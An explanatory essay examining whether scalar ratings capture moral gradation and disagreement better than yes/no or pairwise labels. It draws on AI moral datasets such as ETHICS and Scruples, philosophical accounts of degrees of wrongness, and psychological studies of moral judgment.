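# Pluralism in moral judgment: do scalar ratings capture it better than yes/no or pairwise labels?

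## What do yes/no, pairwise and scalar labels record?

Moral judgment is the evaluation of an act or a situation by some set of norms or principles. Researchers write short descriptions of actions and ask people to judge them, either to study moral judgment in large numbers of people or to build AI systems that predict it. Each recorded answer is a label, and the people who answer are annotators. Three formats are common. A binary label is a yes/no verdict on one action, a pairwise comparison is a choice of the better of two actions, and a scalar rating is a number on a fixed scale, often 1 to 5.

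Some researchers argue that moral reasoning is "continuous and pluralistic", and that a system that learns only from yes/no verdicts or choices between two options misses this. They think ratings capture it better. The phrase comes from an early version of *MM-SCALE* (2026), by Park, Deng and colleagues, which introduced a collection of pictures and actions with five-point ratings.

Dana's friend gives a dull speech at a wedding and afterwards asks her how it went. To spare his feelings, she says she loved it. An annotator, Ruth, has to judge Dana.

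When asked whether the lie was acceptable, Ruth answers yes. Her answer doesn't record how acceptable she finds it, since she would also answer yes if Dana had brought him a glass of water.

When asked which was better, the lie or telling him in front of the guests that the speech dragged, Ruth picks the lie. This pairwise label records how she ranks the two acts, but not whether she thinks either was wrong. If the comparison is forced, meaning she can't answer "tie" or "cannot say", she has to pick one even when she has no view.

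Asked to rate how acceptable the lie was from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable), Ruth gives it a 4. This rating records both which side she takes and how far she leans that way, but it also introduces uncertainty about what she means by 4 and whether her neighbor's 4 means the same. None of the three answers shows whether Ruth considered honesty or kindness, though she may well have weighed both.

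### From labels to a target

Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, survey 45 moral datasets and distinguish the scenario, which describes the case, from the label, which is somebody's judgment of it. Several annotators usually judge the same scenario, so researchers must also choose a target, which is what the model should reproduce. Suppose Ruth and Omar accept Dana's lie and Lena does not. A majority vote makes the target "acceptable", while keeping the split makes it the two-thirds share who accept the lie. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, write the second kind of target as P(j | q, π), the probability that a population π would give judgment j on moral question q.

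Researchers test a model by comparing its outputs with the target and counting matches or measuring distances. They train it by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the target. In both cases, the target is human opinion. Clausen and colleagues therefore object to measures such as "accuracy", because the word implies that whatever the annotators said is the moral truth.

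A model trained on binary labels usually also outputs a probability, such as 0.9 that the label is "acceptable". This number measures the model's confidence in the label, not how acceptable the act is. A good model should assign 0.99 both to holding a door open and to giving a kidney to a stranger, though few people think the two acts are morally equal.

Developers often use human labels to train chatbots indirectly, through a reward model, which learns from the labels to score each output. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls this a preference model and describes how it supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely, without an annotator needing to look at the new responses. A reward model gives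 one number per response whether the annotators gave yes/no verdicts, pairwise choices or scalar ratings, so its continuous scores are not evidence that anybody judged on a continuous scale.

Askell and colleagues also compared preference models with models trained to imitate good examples, using models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Preference modeling did much better than imitation when the data came from a ranking of many possibilities, but about equally well when there were only two possible labels. However, they had only three ranked datasets and six binary ones, and the tasks differed in many other ways (summarizing text is in one group, checking computer code in the other), so the label format may not explain all of the gap.

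### From choices to scores

Turning pairwise choices into numbers takes a formula, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a score r and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose Dana's lie has a score of 2 and the blunt truth a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick the lie 73% of the time, since 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1 / 1.37 ≈ 0.73. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when the lie scores 2 points higher. To fit the model, researchers find the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

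Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, and no score marks the point where acts stop being acceptable. The 73% is also ambiguous, because the formula fits two situations equally well. Ruth alone could be wavering, picking the lie on 73 of 100 occasions, or 73 of a hundred people could firmly prefer the lie while the other 27 firmly prefer the truth. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that models of this family reduce all the evidence about a choice to a single score difference and treat any indecision as noise between two decisive answers.

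### Ordinal and interval scales

The type of scale determines how a set of numbers can be used. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the items. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. In degrees Celsius, for example, the difference between 10 and 15 is the same as the difference between 20 and 25.

This matters when researchers average ratings. Suppose two annotators give Dana's lie a 2 and a 5, and both give a 4 to a different reply, in which she changes the subject. The means are 3.5 and 4, so changing the subject ranks higher. But if the scale is only ordinal, a researcher could just as well label its top step 8 instead of 5, since the order of the answers stays the same. The lie would then have a mean of 5 and rank higher. A ranking by means avoids this problem only if the steps between ratings have a definite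 size. Park and colleagues describe their 1–5 scale as ordinal and then use the mean rating as the target, which is common practice but assumes that the ratings convey more than order.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) uses pairwise comparisons for its task about well-being. It rejects simple good/bad labels because well-being has many degrees, and it gives two reasons for preferring comparisons to ratings. First, utilities (numbers for how good a state is for somebody) are fixed only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the information they carry. There is therefore no correct answer to whether a pleasant afternoon is a 3 or a 4. Second, a coarse scale makes it hard to separate scenarios that are nearly equally good.

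This team chose pairwise labels because it cared about degrees, which counts against the claim that such labels miss them. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices correctly, which is a big assumption, the differences between its scores are also meaningful, because a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference anywhere along the scale. A 1–5 rating does not by itself guarantee that equal gaps mean the same thing.

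### The formats in moral datasets

Large collections of moral labels for language models appeared around 2020. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) presents social norms as short, free-text rules of thumb, with categorical labels for attributes such as social judgment and cultural pressure. *Scruples* (2020) has about 32,000 anecdotes labeled for who was to blame, drawn chiefly from an online forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and a separate set of paired actions for ranking. The ETHICS dataset of Hendrycks and colleagues has over 130,000 examples. Its tasks on justice, duties, virtues and commonsense morality use binary labels, while its well-being task has about 23,000 pairs. The team dropped scenarios on which annotators largely disagreed. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a system that gives short moral verdicts. Delphi combines free-form judgments,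 yes/no answers and 28,000 action pairs from *Scruples*, though its developers did not intend people to use it for comparisons. Clausen and colleagues trace most of the datasets in their survey to ETHICS, *Scruples* and *Social Chemistry 101*, although their table lists 18 of the 45 as independent. Psychological questionnaires used numbered scales before any of these datasets existed, and in 2026 Park and colleagues applied one to 21,977 actions, each shown with a picture and usually rated by three annotators.

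### Three claims inside one

"Continuous and pluralistic" combines three claims that need separate evidence. "Continuous" refers to gradation, the idea that actions can be more or less wrong, not simply wrong or permitted. For example, Dana's lie is less bad than a lie to get at her friend's savings. "Pluralistic" can mean value pluralism, the view that there are several basic moral values that do not reduce to one, so that Ruth must weigh honesty against kindness. It can also mean moral disagreement, in which people judge the same action differently, as when Ruth accepts the lie and Lena does not.

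Flanigan and Si distinguish conflicts among one person's values from disagreements between people because the two call for different remedies. When one person's values conflict, we need to learn how that person wants to resolve the conflict. Settling a disagreement between people takes a fair rule, which we can't get by learning more about Ruth.

Multiple values, degrees of wrongness and disagreement between people can each occur without the others. A strict utilitarian recognizes only one value, well-being, but can still rank acts from slightly to terribly wrong. Someone else may weigh honesty, loyalty and kindness and still think that every act is either permitted or forbidden. A jury can split seven to five even though each juror chooses only between guilty and not guilty.

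*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) draws on 684,360 comments about personal dilemmas, each with a yes/no verdict and a written reason. Earlier work had mostly reduced such verdicts to one label per dilemma, but this paper keeps the whole distribution and gives each dilemma a consensus score from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (everyone agrees). *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) similarly uses 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas, about 400 for each, to score controversy from 0 to 0.5. Both scores are continuous, but they measure how much people disagree, not how wrong they think an act is. One would expect a consensus of 1.0 that murder is wrong, and the same score for pushing into a queue.

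*Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) trains a model on labels for which moral values a text touches on, to move beyond plain right and wrong. It uses only the labels that a majority of annotators agreed on, so the training data omits their disagreement. The paper leaves using all the annotations to future work.

To record both which value an act involves and how strongly, researchers have had to ask for each separately. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), each of 229 acts has one label for its moral foundation (a basic concern such as care, fairness or loyalty) and another for its intensity. When three people checked each act, their majority view matched the original foundation label for 86.5% of the acts, and their median intensity matched the original level exactly for 90.4%. People can evidently give the two answers separately and fairly consistently. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025)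 uses an existing set of chatbot responses and scores each response −1, 0 or +1 on each of six foundations. The scale is very coarse, but the separate scores can show that a response respects fairness and violates loyalty. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) took a more direct approach and gave annotators a form to write in any value, right or duty that was missing for a given action.

Simple labels may also reveal a person's values indirectly, when many of that person's answers are analyzed together. *Scruples* asks whether binary labels are precise enough for decisions in which concerns conflict and reasonable people differ. It analyzes each annotator's whole series of choices between actions with a statistical model meant to explain those choices by a few hidden traits. The idea is that someone who cares a lot about fairness will show it over many simple answers, even if no single answer reveals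 it.

A 1–5 rating can express degree, which a single yes or no cannot. But averaging ratings can hide disagreement. Three ratings of 3 have the same mean as ratings of 1, 3 and 5, so the mean alone cannot distinguish a shared lukewarm view from disagreement. Keeping the individual answers preserves this difference, as it does for yes/no verdicts. Even individual answers, however, do not reveal value pluralism. Ruth might give Dana's lie a 3 because she cares strongly about both honesty and kindness and cannot decide between them, while Omar might give it a 3 because he does not think white lies matter much either way.

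## Does moral wrongness come in degrees?

A rating scale for wrongness assumes that some actions can be more wrong than others. People often talk this way, and few would say that breaking a lunch date is as wrong as murder. But philosophers also classify actions as required, permitted or forbidden, and these deontic categories don't seem to come in degrees. A forbidden act is one that is not permitted, and it is hard to see how one act could be more "not permitted" than another. Hurka (2019) notes in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* that some Stoics accepted this implication and held that all moral mistakes are equal. Most philosophers want to avoid this conclusion, but they disagree about what comes in degrees, and so about what a rating of 2 or 4 could measure.

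### Better and worse without right and wrong

Consequentialists judge acts by how good their consequences are. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure this by well-being. In the traditional version, an act is right if it produces at least as much good as any alternative, and wrong otherwise. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, finds this odd because the amount of good an act does comes in degrees. He defends scalar consequentialism, on which actions are only better or worse than their alternatives, by larger or smaller amounts. He thinks there is no fact, beyond these amounts, about whether an act is right or wrong.

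Norcross argues that, for a utilitarian, crossing a line between wrong and right has no special importance. If the wealthy had to give 10% of their income to charity, giving 9% would be wrong and giving 10% would be right, so the step from 9% to 10% should matter more than the step from 11% to 12%. But for people with equal incomes, both steps raise the same amount for those in need. Norcross then imagines that the line is at $10,000. Smith is wavering between giving $9,000 and $10,000, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000, so Jones's increase would be $1 larger. If we could persuade only one of them to give the larger sum, no utilitarian would think it more important to persuade Smith, although only Smith would cross the line. Norcross adds that any threshold is arbitrary, like the convention of giving medals to the first three runners.

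He addresses this argument to people already drawn to consequentialism. It has much less force against deontologists, who think some kinds of act, such as lying, are wrong for reasons besides their results. A gift of $9,000 differs from one of $10,000 only in amount, whereas Dana either lied about the wedding speech or didn't. Some writers on consequentialism also reject the argument. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, sees no problem in deriving absolutes like right and wrong from a property that comes in degrees. A speed limit similarly divides speeds into legal and illegal. Lawlor thinks arguments like the one about Smith and Jones show only that consequentialists don't care about permissibility, which is compatible with some acts being impermissible.

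The main objection to Norcross is that morality has to guide action by telling us what we must and must not do. He sets it out as an argument with three premises: a theory that doesn't guide action is no good, a theory that doesn't tell us what we ought to do doesn't guide action, and scalar utilitarianism doesn't tell us what we ought to do. Norcross accepts the first premise if "guide" means "give reasons for acting", and he accepts the third. He rejects the second, arguing that if one act is better than another, that is already a reason to prefer it, and a stronger reason when the difference is larger. For example, his judgment that cauliflower is better for him than pizza affects what he eats, and affects it more the bigger he thinks the difference is.

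Pizza is a convenient example because hardly anyone thinks that eating it is forbidden. The philosopher Elinor Mason raises the harder case of a child who needs life-saving treatment. An adult may refuse such treatment for herself, but parents may not refuse it for their child, and Mason concludes that some reasons have the force of commands. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025) replies that the reasons for saving the child are immensely stronger than those against, and that very strong reasons can feel like commands. He also allows that a society may be better off if its members talk of demands and blame those who ignore them. On this view, prohibitions have a place in social practice but not in the foundations of morality. This won't satisfy someone who thinks that killing one person to save five is forbidden even when it has the better result, but that person is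 objecting to consequentialism as a whole.

Despite its name, scalar consequentialism gives only limited support to scalar ratings. Norcross ranks the options open to one person in one situation, while Ruth gave Dana's lie a 4 without naming any alternative. He thinks that calling an act "right" requires a benchmark, which depends on the conversation. Suppose someone rescues seven people from a burning building and could have saved ten at greater risk. Two observers may agree about how much better each further rescue would have been but disagree about whether the person acted well, because one expected seven rescues and the other ten. Annotators could disagree about Dana in the same way if Ruth compares the lie with a cruel remark and Lena with a tactful truth. A pairwise comparison that also recorded the size of the difference would be closer to Norcross's view.

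### Serious wrongs and gray areas

Hurka holds that an act is either wrong or not, but that wrong acts can be more or less seriously wrong. He compares wrongness to being over six feet tall. A person is either over six feet or not, but someone who is six feet ten is over by much more than someone who is six feet one. More serious wrongs call for more guilt and, other things being equal, more blame.

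The underlying quantity, analogous to height, is the strength of a person's duties. Hurka takes this from W. D. Ross, who held that we have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, which we must weigh against each other when they conflict. But a wrong act often fulfills one duty while violating another, and there are at least two ways to score it. Suppose one act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfills one of strength 6, while another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfills one of strength 1. On what Hurka calls the absolute strength view, only the violated duty counts, so the first act is worse, by 10 to 6. On what he calls the gap view, we subtract the strength of the fulfilled duty, so the second is worse, by 5 to 4.

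Hurka thinks the gap view is right for duties to do good. Someone who ought to save ten people from drowning but saves only six, so as not to miss a television show, acts wrongly, but less seriously than if he had saved nobody. The gap view seems less plausible for a doctor who kills one person and uses the organs to save five patients. The five lives don't seem to make the killing much less serious, though they seem to count for something, because killing one to save five is less bad than killing one to save two. Hurka therefore suggests mixing the two views for duties like the one not to kill. Suppose killing an innocent person were permissible only to save at least twenty lives. Killing one to save five would then be as serious as failing to save twenty people on the absolute strength view, and fifteen on the gap view, which subtracts the five lives saved. A mixed view with equal weights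 gives seventeen and a half. Hurka admits that others may not share his intuitions, and that applying the gap view everywhere is defensible.

Two annotators could agree that Dana's lie was wrong, and on how much honesty and kindness matter, yet rate it differently because only one of them subtracts the kindness when judging how wrong the lie was. An annotator who thinks the lie was permissible has no degree of seriousness to report. Hurka allows that some right acts are more importantly right than others, as saving ten lives is more important than keeping a minor promise, but that importance depends on the strength of the duty the act fulfills. The upper half of a scale from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" would then not measure quite the same thing as the lower half.

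Hurka's account also requires duties that vary in strength, which some moral theories lack. Under one of Kant's tests, an act is wrong if a world in which everyone acted on the same principle would be self-contradictory. On a straightforward reading, self-contradiction doesn't come in degrees, so the test makes falsely promising to have lunch as wrong as murder. Hurka counts this against the theory.

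Peterson's (2023) gradualist hypothesis, in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, is the stronger claim that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. His examples include abortion and white lies. Murder is more wrong than speeding because more is at stake, but both could still be entirely wrong, so this comparison does not establish the hypothesis. He does not base the hypothesis on the fact that things can be partly good and partly bad, as *The Magic Flute* has great music and a weak libretto. Even if actions are mixed in this way, the best available one could still be simply right.

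The hypothesis that wrongness comes in degrees differs from the claim that "wrong" is vague. Peterson borrows a case from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, in which a noisy party is clearly fine at 8 pm, clearly wrong at 3 am and hard to judge at midnight. If "wrong" is vague, there is no sharp point at which the noise becomes wrong. But there could also be a separate category, "somewhat right and somewhat wrong", with sharp boundaries on both sides. An annotator who gives the midnight party a 3 may be unable to decide whether it is wrong, or she may think it belongs in that middle category. On the traditional view, which Peterson calls the binary theory, only the first of these could be correct.

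Does this kind of gradation depend on having several moral values? Peterson's earlier book, *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013), combined degrees of wrongness with the claim that an act's status depends on several irreducible moral aspects. *Degrees and Dimensions of Rightness* disputes that degrees arise only because there are several dimensions. In *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, Sinhababu (2018) also defends degrees of rightness and wrongness and, unlike Norcross, builds them into a consequentialist theory.

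### Bad, forbidden, wrong and blameworthy

Psychologists have measured moral judgment with very different questions. Some ask how bad an act is, and others ask whether it is permissible, how wrong it is or how much blame the person deserves. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of this research, Malle (2021) argues that these questions elicit separate kinds of judgment: evaluations, norm judgments, wrongness judgments and blame judgments.

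Evaluations, such as "bad", can apply to nearly anything, including accidents and unfunny jokes. Norm judgments concern what is permissible, required or forbidden, and people often make them before anyone has acted. Wrongness judgments apply to intentional violations of a moral norm. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong", Malle found only one that arguably described something unintentional. Wrongness also depends on the person's reasons. It is normally wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not when he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Blame falls on the person and, as Hurka points out, depends partly on motive, culpable ignorance and duress, so two people who tell the same lie can deserve different amounts of blame.

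Only some moral judgments seem to come in degrees naturally. Malle searched a billion words of American English for phrases such as "how bad" and "more permissible". "Bad" occurred 216 times more often in phrases that express degree than in categorical ones. For "permissible" and other norm words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. These counts show how people usually talk, and people might still be able to grade permissibility if a researcher asked them to. But Malle counts "acceptable" among the norm words, so annotators using a five-point acceptability scale have to grade something that people mostly treat as yes or no. They may well use the scale to rate something else, such as how bad the act was or how sure they are.

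Malle also describes an experiment from 2012 that separated badness from wrongness. Participants judged a theft of $1,000 worth of clothing by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their ratings of how bad the theft was varied with how close they were to the thief, but their ratings of how morally wrong it was did not. If annotators rate how bad an act is for one dataset and how wrong it is for another, the ratings can differ even if the annotators have the same moral views.

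### What changes the judgments

*Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude* (2017) tested whether people compare the severity of wrongs the way they compare sizes. A preliminary study established the relative severity of 20 moral violations. A second group of participants then decided which violation was more severe in each of the 190 possible pairs, while the researchers timed their answers.

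The response times showed two effects typical of magnitude comparisons. One was a distance effect, in which people decide faster when two items are further apart. For example, they pick the larger number faster from 9 and 2 than from 9 and 8. The other was a semantic congruity effect, in which people answer faster when the question matches the end of the scale where both items lie. For example, they pick the larger of two large animals faster than the smaller.

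This is good evidence that people can order wrongs by severity and that they see some as further apart than others. It doesn't show that wrongness itself comes in degrees, since all 20 items were violations, and Hurka would expect wrong acts to differ in seriousness. The evidence also came from pairwise comparisons, where the choices alone gave an order and the response times added information about distance.

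Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, varied the amount of wrongdoing while keeping the kind of act the same. They compared harmful acts with violations of purity, such as sacrilege and deviant sexual acts. They wrote a low-dosage and a high-dosage version of each act, using the same pairs of words for both kinds. For instance, one item described a person throwing a small or large rock at a farm animal, and its counterpart described someone eating a small or large amount of flesh from a dead body. Participants rated the wrongness of each act from 0 to 100.

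In the first study, with 177 participants, each person saw only one version of each act. A higher dosage raised the ratings of harmful acts by 14.6 points on average and those of impure acts by 4.2. In the second study, 81 participants rated both versions, and the differences were 12.0 and 2.9 points. The two kinds of act had similar average ratings, which makes it less likely that the ratings of impure acts had no room to rise. Across the 16 acts in the second study, dosage had smaller effects on those that people found more impure (a correlation of −0.69). How harmful people found an act did not reliably predict the effect of dosage, but the correlations for harm and impurity did not differ significantly.

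Rottman and Young explain this by a "mere trace" rule, on which any amount of impurity counts nearly as much as a lot. But using the same words for both kinds of act does not guarantee that the amounts were comparable. The difference in impurity between a tiny and a huge house on sacred ground may not match the difference in harm between a tiny and a huge bruise. Judgments that barely respond to amount can also still come in degrees. Someone may think that drawing graffiti on a church is much less wrong than eating human flesh, and that the number of churches hardly matters.

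The result fits the severity study, which compared different kinds of violation, whereas Rottman and Young varied the amount within one kind. It also suggests that Norcross's reasoning about charity matches how people think about some wrongs better than others. People treat harm partly as a quantity, though far from proportionally, since the high-dosage harms included punching 20 people instead of one. They treat impurity more like a deontologist treats lying, caring most about whether it happened.

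Amount also affects praise and blame differently. *Is an eye truly for an eye?* (Tan, Anderson and Basu, 2025) reports four experiments with 1,617 participants. In the first, which analyzed answers from 210 people, participants compared two agents who had done the same kind of thing to different extents. For example, some read about one person who donated 410 cans of food in a year and another who donated 520, while others read about two people who stole those amounts. They rated how much more praise or blame one deserved than the other, from 1 (equal) to 7 (much more). Over three such scenarios, the average was 3.33 for good acts and 2.65 for bad ones. The same difference in amount therefore mattered more for praise, although both averages were below the middle of the scale.

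Tan and colleagues think that bad acts provoke more emotional judgments, which are less sensitive to quantity. The gap was smaller for participants who cared less about the moral issue involved. However, they also discuss a study by Klein and Epley (2014) that seems to point the other way. In that study, people judged a selfish act more harshly than an equal split but didn't judge a selfless act much differently from one. The two designs aren't quite comparable, because one compares larger and smaller thefts, while the other compares a fair act with acts that fall short of fairness or go beyond it. Both results count against assuming that judgments of good and bad acts respond equally to the same change. Tan and colleagues asked about praise and blame, so their results don't show how wrong people thought the thefts were.

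### Mildly wrong or probably wrong

A rating can also mix up severity with confidence. The philosopher Michael Smith distinguishes the certitude of an evaluative judgment (how confident someone is in it) from its importance (how much they think is at stake).

The same wrongness rating can express confidence that an act is mildly wrong or uncertainty about whether it is very wrong or not wrong at all. Suppose Dana tells her friend's brother about the friend's debts, and Lena and Omar both rate this 2 out of 5. Lena is certain that it was a minor breach of confidence. Omar doesn't know whether the debts were a secret. He thinks Dana betrayed her friend if they were and did nothing wrong if they weren't. On a seriousness scale from 0 to 10, Lena is sure that the act scores 4, while Omar gives even odds to 0 and 8, which also average 4.

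Omar's doubt is about a fact, so a fuller description of the case would remove it. Other doubts are moral, and someone may know all the facts about an abortion and still be unsure which moral view of it is true. Hurka describes an argument by the philosopher Andrew Sepielli that we can't go by probabilities alone in such cases. If an act is slightly wrong on one view, but refusing to do it is terribly wrong on a rival view, he argues, we should do it even if the first view is somewhat more likely to be true.

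Hurka also discusses an example from Frank Jackson that shows why we need both quantities. A doctor can choose among three treatments. One of the first two would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which. The third is safe and would cure him almost entirely. Given all the facts, the third treatment is certain to be wrong, because one of the others would be better, while each of the first two has a 50% chance of being right. A doctor who only wanted to minimize her chance of acting wrongly would therefore choose one of the first two and run a 50% risk of killing the patient. She does better to multiply the chance of each wrong by its seriousness and choose the treatment with the lowest result. If giving the safe treatment has a seriousness of 1 and killing the patient has a seriousness of 100, the safe treatment scores 1 and each of the others scores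 50.

To do this sum for Dana, we would need to ask annotators separately how wrong the act would be and how sure they are. Lena and Omar both gave a rating of 2, so an AI system given only these ratings would have no reason to treat their judgments differently. Yet asking the friend whether his debts were a secret could completely change Omar's rating and would not change Lena's.

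## What do yes/no labels lose, and when are they enough?

Suppose 100 people rate two actions, reading a friend's diary and publishing it online, on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable). All of them give reading it a 2 and publishing it a 1. If a researcher then counts anything below 3 as "wrong", both actions get that label with 100% of the vote. Everyone thought publishing the diary was worse, but the labels don't record that difference, whether it is one of wrongness or only of seriousness. Asking another thousand people who felt the same way wouldn't recover it.

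This also happens in real datasets. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) describes a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples modeled on ETHICS. In it, making a garlic stir-fry for a daughter's lunch before her date is labeled "unacceptable," the same label that poisoning the lunch would get.

A model's confidence in a yes/no label doesn't measure how wrong an act is. One of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on ETHICS gave a 99.7% probability that kicking one's dog was wrong, and 97% for turning human bodies into atoms for paperclips. Both yes/no verdicts are right, but if the probabilities were read as degrees of wrongness, kicking the dog would be slightly worse.

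### Vote shares measure consensus

When people disagree, the share who vote "wrong" is a continuous measure that can sometimes stand in for severity. Suppose everyone sees an act in roughly the same way, with a little random variation. More people will then vote "wrong" on worse acts, so a share of 70% rather than 55% suggests a worse act. The Bradley–Terry model relies on similar variation to estimate the distances between items from pairwise choices. But once everyone votes "wrong", the share stays at 100% however much worse the act becomes.

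The share can also mislead when people hold different moral views. Suppose 60 of 100 people rate fox hunting 1 and the other 40 rate it 3, while 90 rate queue-jumping 2 and the other 10 rate it 3. With the same cutoff, 60% vote against fox hunting and 90% against queue-jumping, but fox hunting has the lower mean rating (1.8 against 2.1), and most people put it at the very bottom of the scale. The vote share measures consensus, which is useful to know but is not the same as how bad an act is. Clausen and colleagues accordingly treat agreement between people as a measure of "empirical moral certainty".

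*Social Chemistry 101* asks annotators to judge how good or bad an action is, coded from −2 to 2, and separately to estimate how many people would agree, coded from 0 to 4. For one of its graphs, the paper multiplies the two numbers, which can give very different judgments the same score. A very bad act with middling agreement scores −2 × 2 = −4, and a mildly bad act that everyone condemns scores −1 × 4 = −4. The paper acknowledges that multiplying ordinal values isn't strictly legitimate and offers the graph only as an illustration. The agreement figure is also each annotator's guess about other people, which is cheaper to collect than a vote but could be wrong.

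### Datasets of clear-cut cases

Vote shares can indicate something about severity only where people disagree, and ETHICS leaves out most disagreement because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut examples, not dilemmas. They count "I broke into a building" as wrong, even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. For the short commonsense scenarios, they asked paid online workers to write about one act that was clearly wrong and another that was not clearly wrong, and they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. The label "wrong" therefore means that the person clearly should not have acted that way, and the other label covers everything from heroic acts to ones people have doubts about.

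Five other workers then relabeled each scenario, and the team kept it if at least four agreed. The tasks on justice and duties used the same rule, while the task on virtues required all three of its workers to agree. The longer commonsense scenarios came from the online forum that also supplied most of the anecdotes in *Scruples*, and the team kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. The vote share on these posts is always close to 0% or 100%, so it carries almost no information about severity.

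A panel of five could let some divisive scenarios into the dataset as clear-cut. If the public were evenly split on a scenario, at least four out of five people picked at random would still agree three times in eight. Probably not many divisive scenarios got in this way, because the workers were trying to write clear ones.

*Scruples* keeps the full distribution of votes on such posts, with 625,000 judgments in all, and concludes that many situations are "naturally divisive". The forum posts in ETHICS alone would give the opposite impression, largely because of the 95% rule.

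Hendrycks and colleagues made a separate set of about 1,000 long scenarios that had divided forum users, with between 40% and 60% on each side, and tested whether their models' predictions were less confident on these than on clear cases. When a divisive scenario was paired with a clear one, the three models they tested were less confident on the divisive one 58%, 69% and 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These models date from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones may well do better. But we would expect this result from training on labels that contain hardly any divided cases.

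Takeshita and Rzepka also dropped examples on which their three or four raters split. Their questions about well-being, which ask which of two situations is happier, had a kappa of only 0.18, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They attribute the low agreement to well-being being subjective, and argue that the dataset's quality doesn't suffer because they excluded the examples with significant disagreement. Filtering does remove careless labels, but it also leaves later users without a measure of disagreement. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 93% of the labels in a sample of the remaining well-being questions, and that score doesn't show how much the raters had disagreed.

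The same problem affects comparisons between cultures. When workers in India relabeled the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS, their majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. But those scenarios had already passed the filter, so the figure doesn't show how far the two groups agree on contested questions. The ETHICS items reused in later datasets passed the same filter, and Clausen and colleagues warn that such reuse makes the original's shortcomings harder to see.

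Researchers who use rating scales can still filter out disagreement. In the first version of their dataset, Park and colleagues removed items whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.2, about 4.8% of the data. With three raters on a five-point scale, this cutoff removes every item on which two raters differ by three or more points. For example, it keeps an action rated 2, 3 and 4 but drops one rated 1, 3 and 5. It removed far less than a 95% rule would remove from a divisive forum, but the items it removed were the ones with the strongest disagreement.

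### The same verdict for different reasons

People can also agree on a verdict without agreeing on why. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues studied this in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), using 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five tasks. They chose short items that seemed to depend on moral considerations and left out those that factual knowledge or the wording alone could settle. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven language models, including three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2).

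Annotators who judged a commonsense item morally wrong also chose one or more of ten reasons: harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, making amends, doing good, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respect. The list comes from the philosopher Robert Audi, who built on Ross's theory of prima facie duties. For items about duties, annotators decided whether an excuse was reasonable and whether it was irrelevant, impossible to fulfil, morally right or morally wrong. They could then add reasons from the list of ten. For items about justice, they chose a reason such as "deserved" or "partial". In the other two tasks, they wrote their reasons as free text, which the study did not analyze.

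The commercial models matched the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items, and the human annotators agreed with each other at about the same rate, 88.1%. Agreement about reasons was much lower. For the list of ten reasons, Machidon and colleagues divided the number of reasons both judges chose by the number at least one judge chose. If Ruth objects to a lie as untruthful and disrespectful, and Lena objects to it as untruthful and harmful, they share one reason out of three and score 0.33. Where annotators could pick only one option, the study counted how often two judges picked the same one.

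| Reasons compared | Between people | Between commercial models | Between people and all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense: ten reasons (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Duties: ten reasons (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Duties: status of the excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Justice: type of reason (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

People's reasons overlapped with the models' only a little less than with each other's. On the commonsense items, the overlap scores were 0.35 between people and models and 0.42 among people, so most of the mismatch between people and models also exists among people. Some of this mismatch may be noise, because the categories overlap. Hitting someone, for example, is both harmful and disrespectful, and the same annotator might tick one reason on one occasion and both on another.

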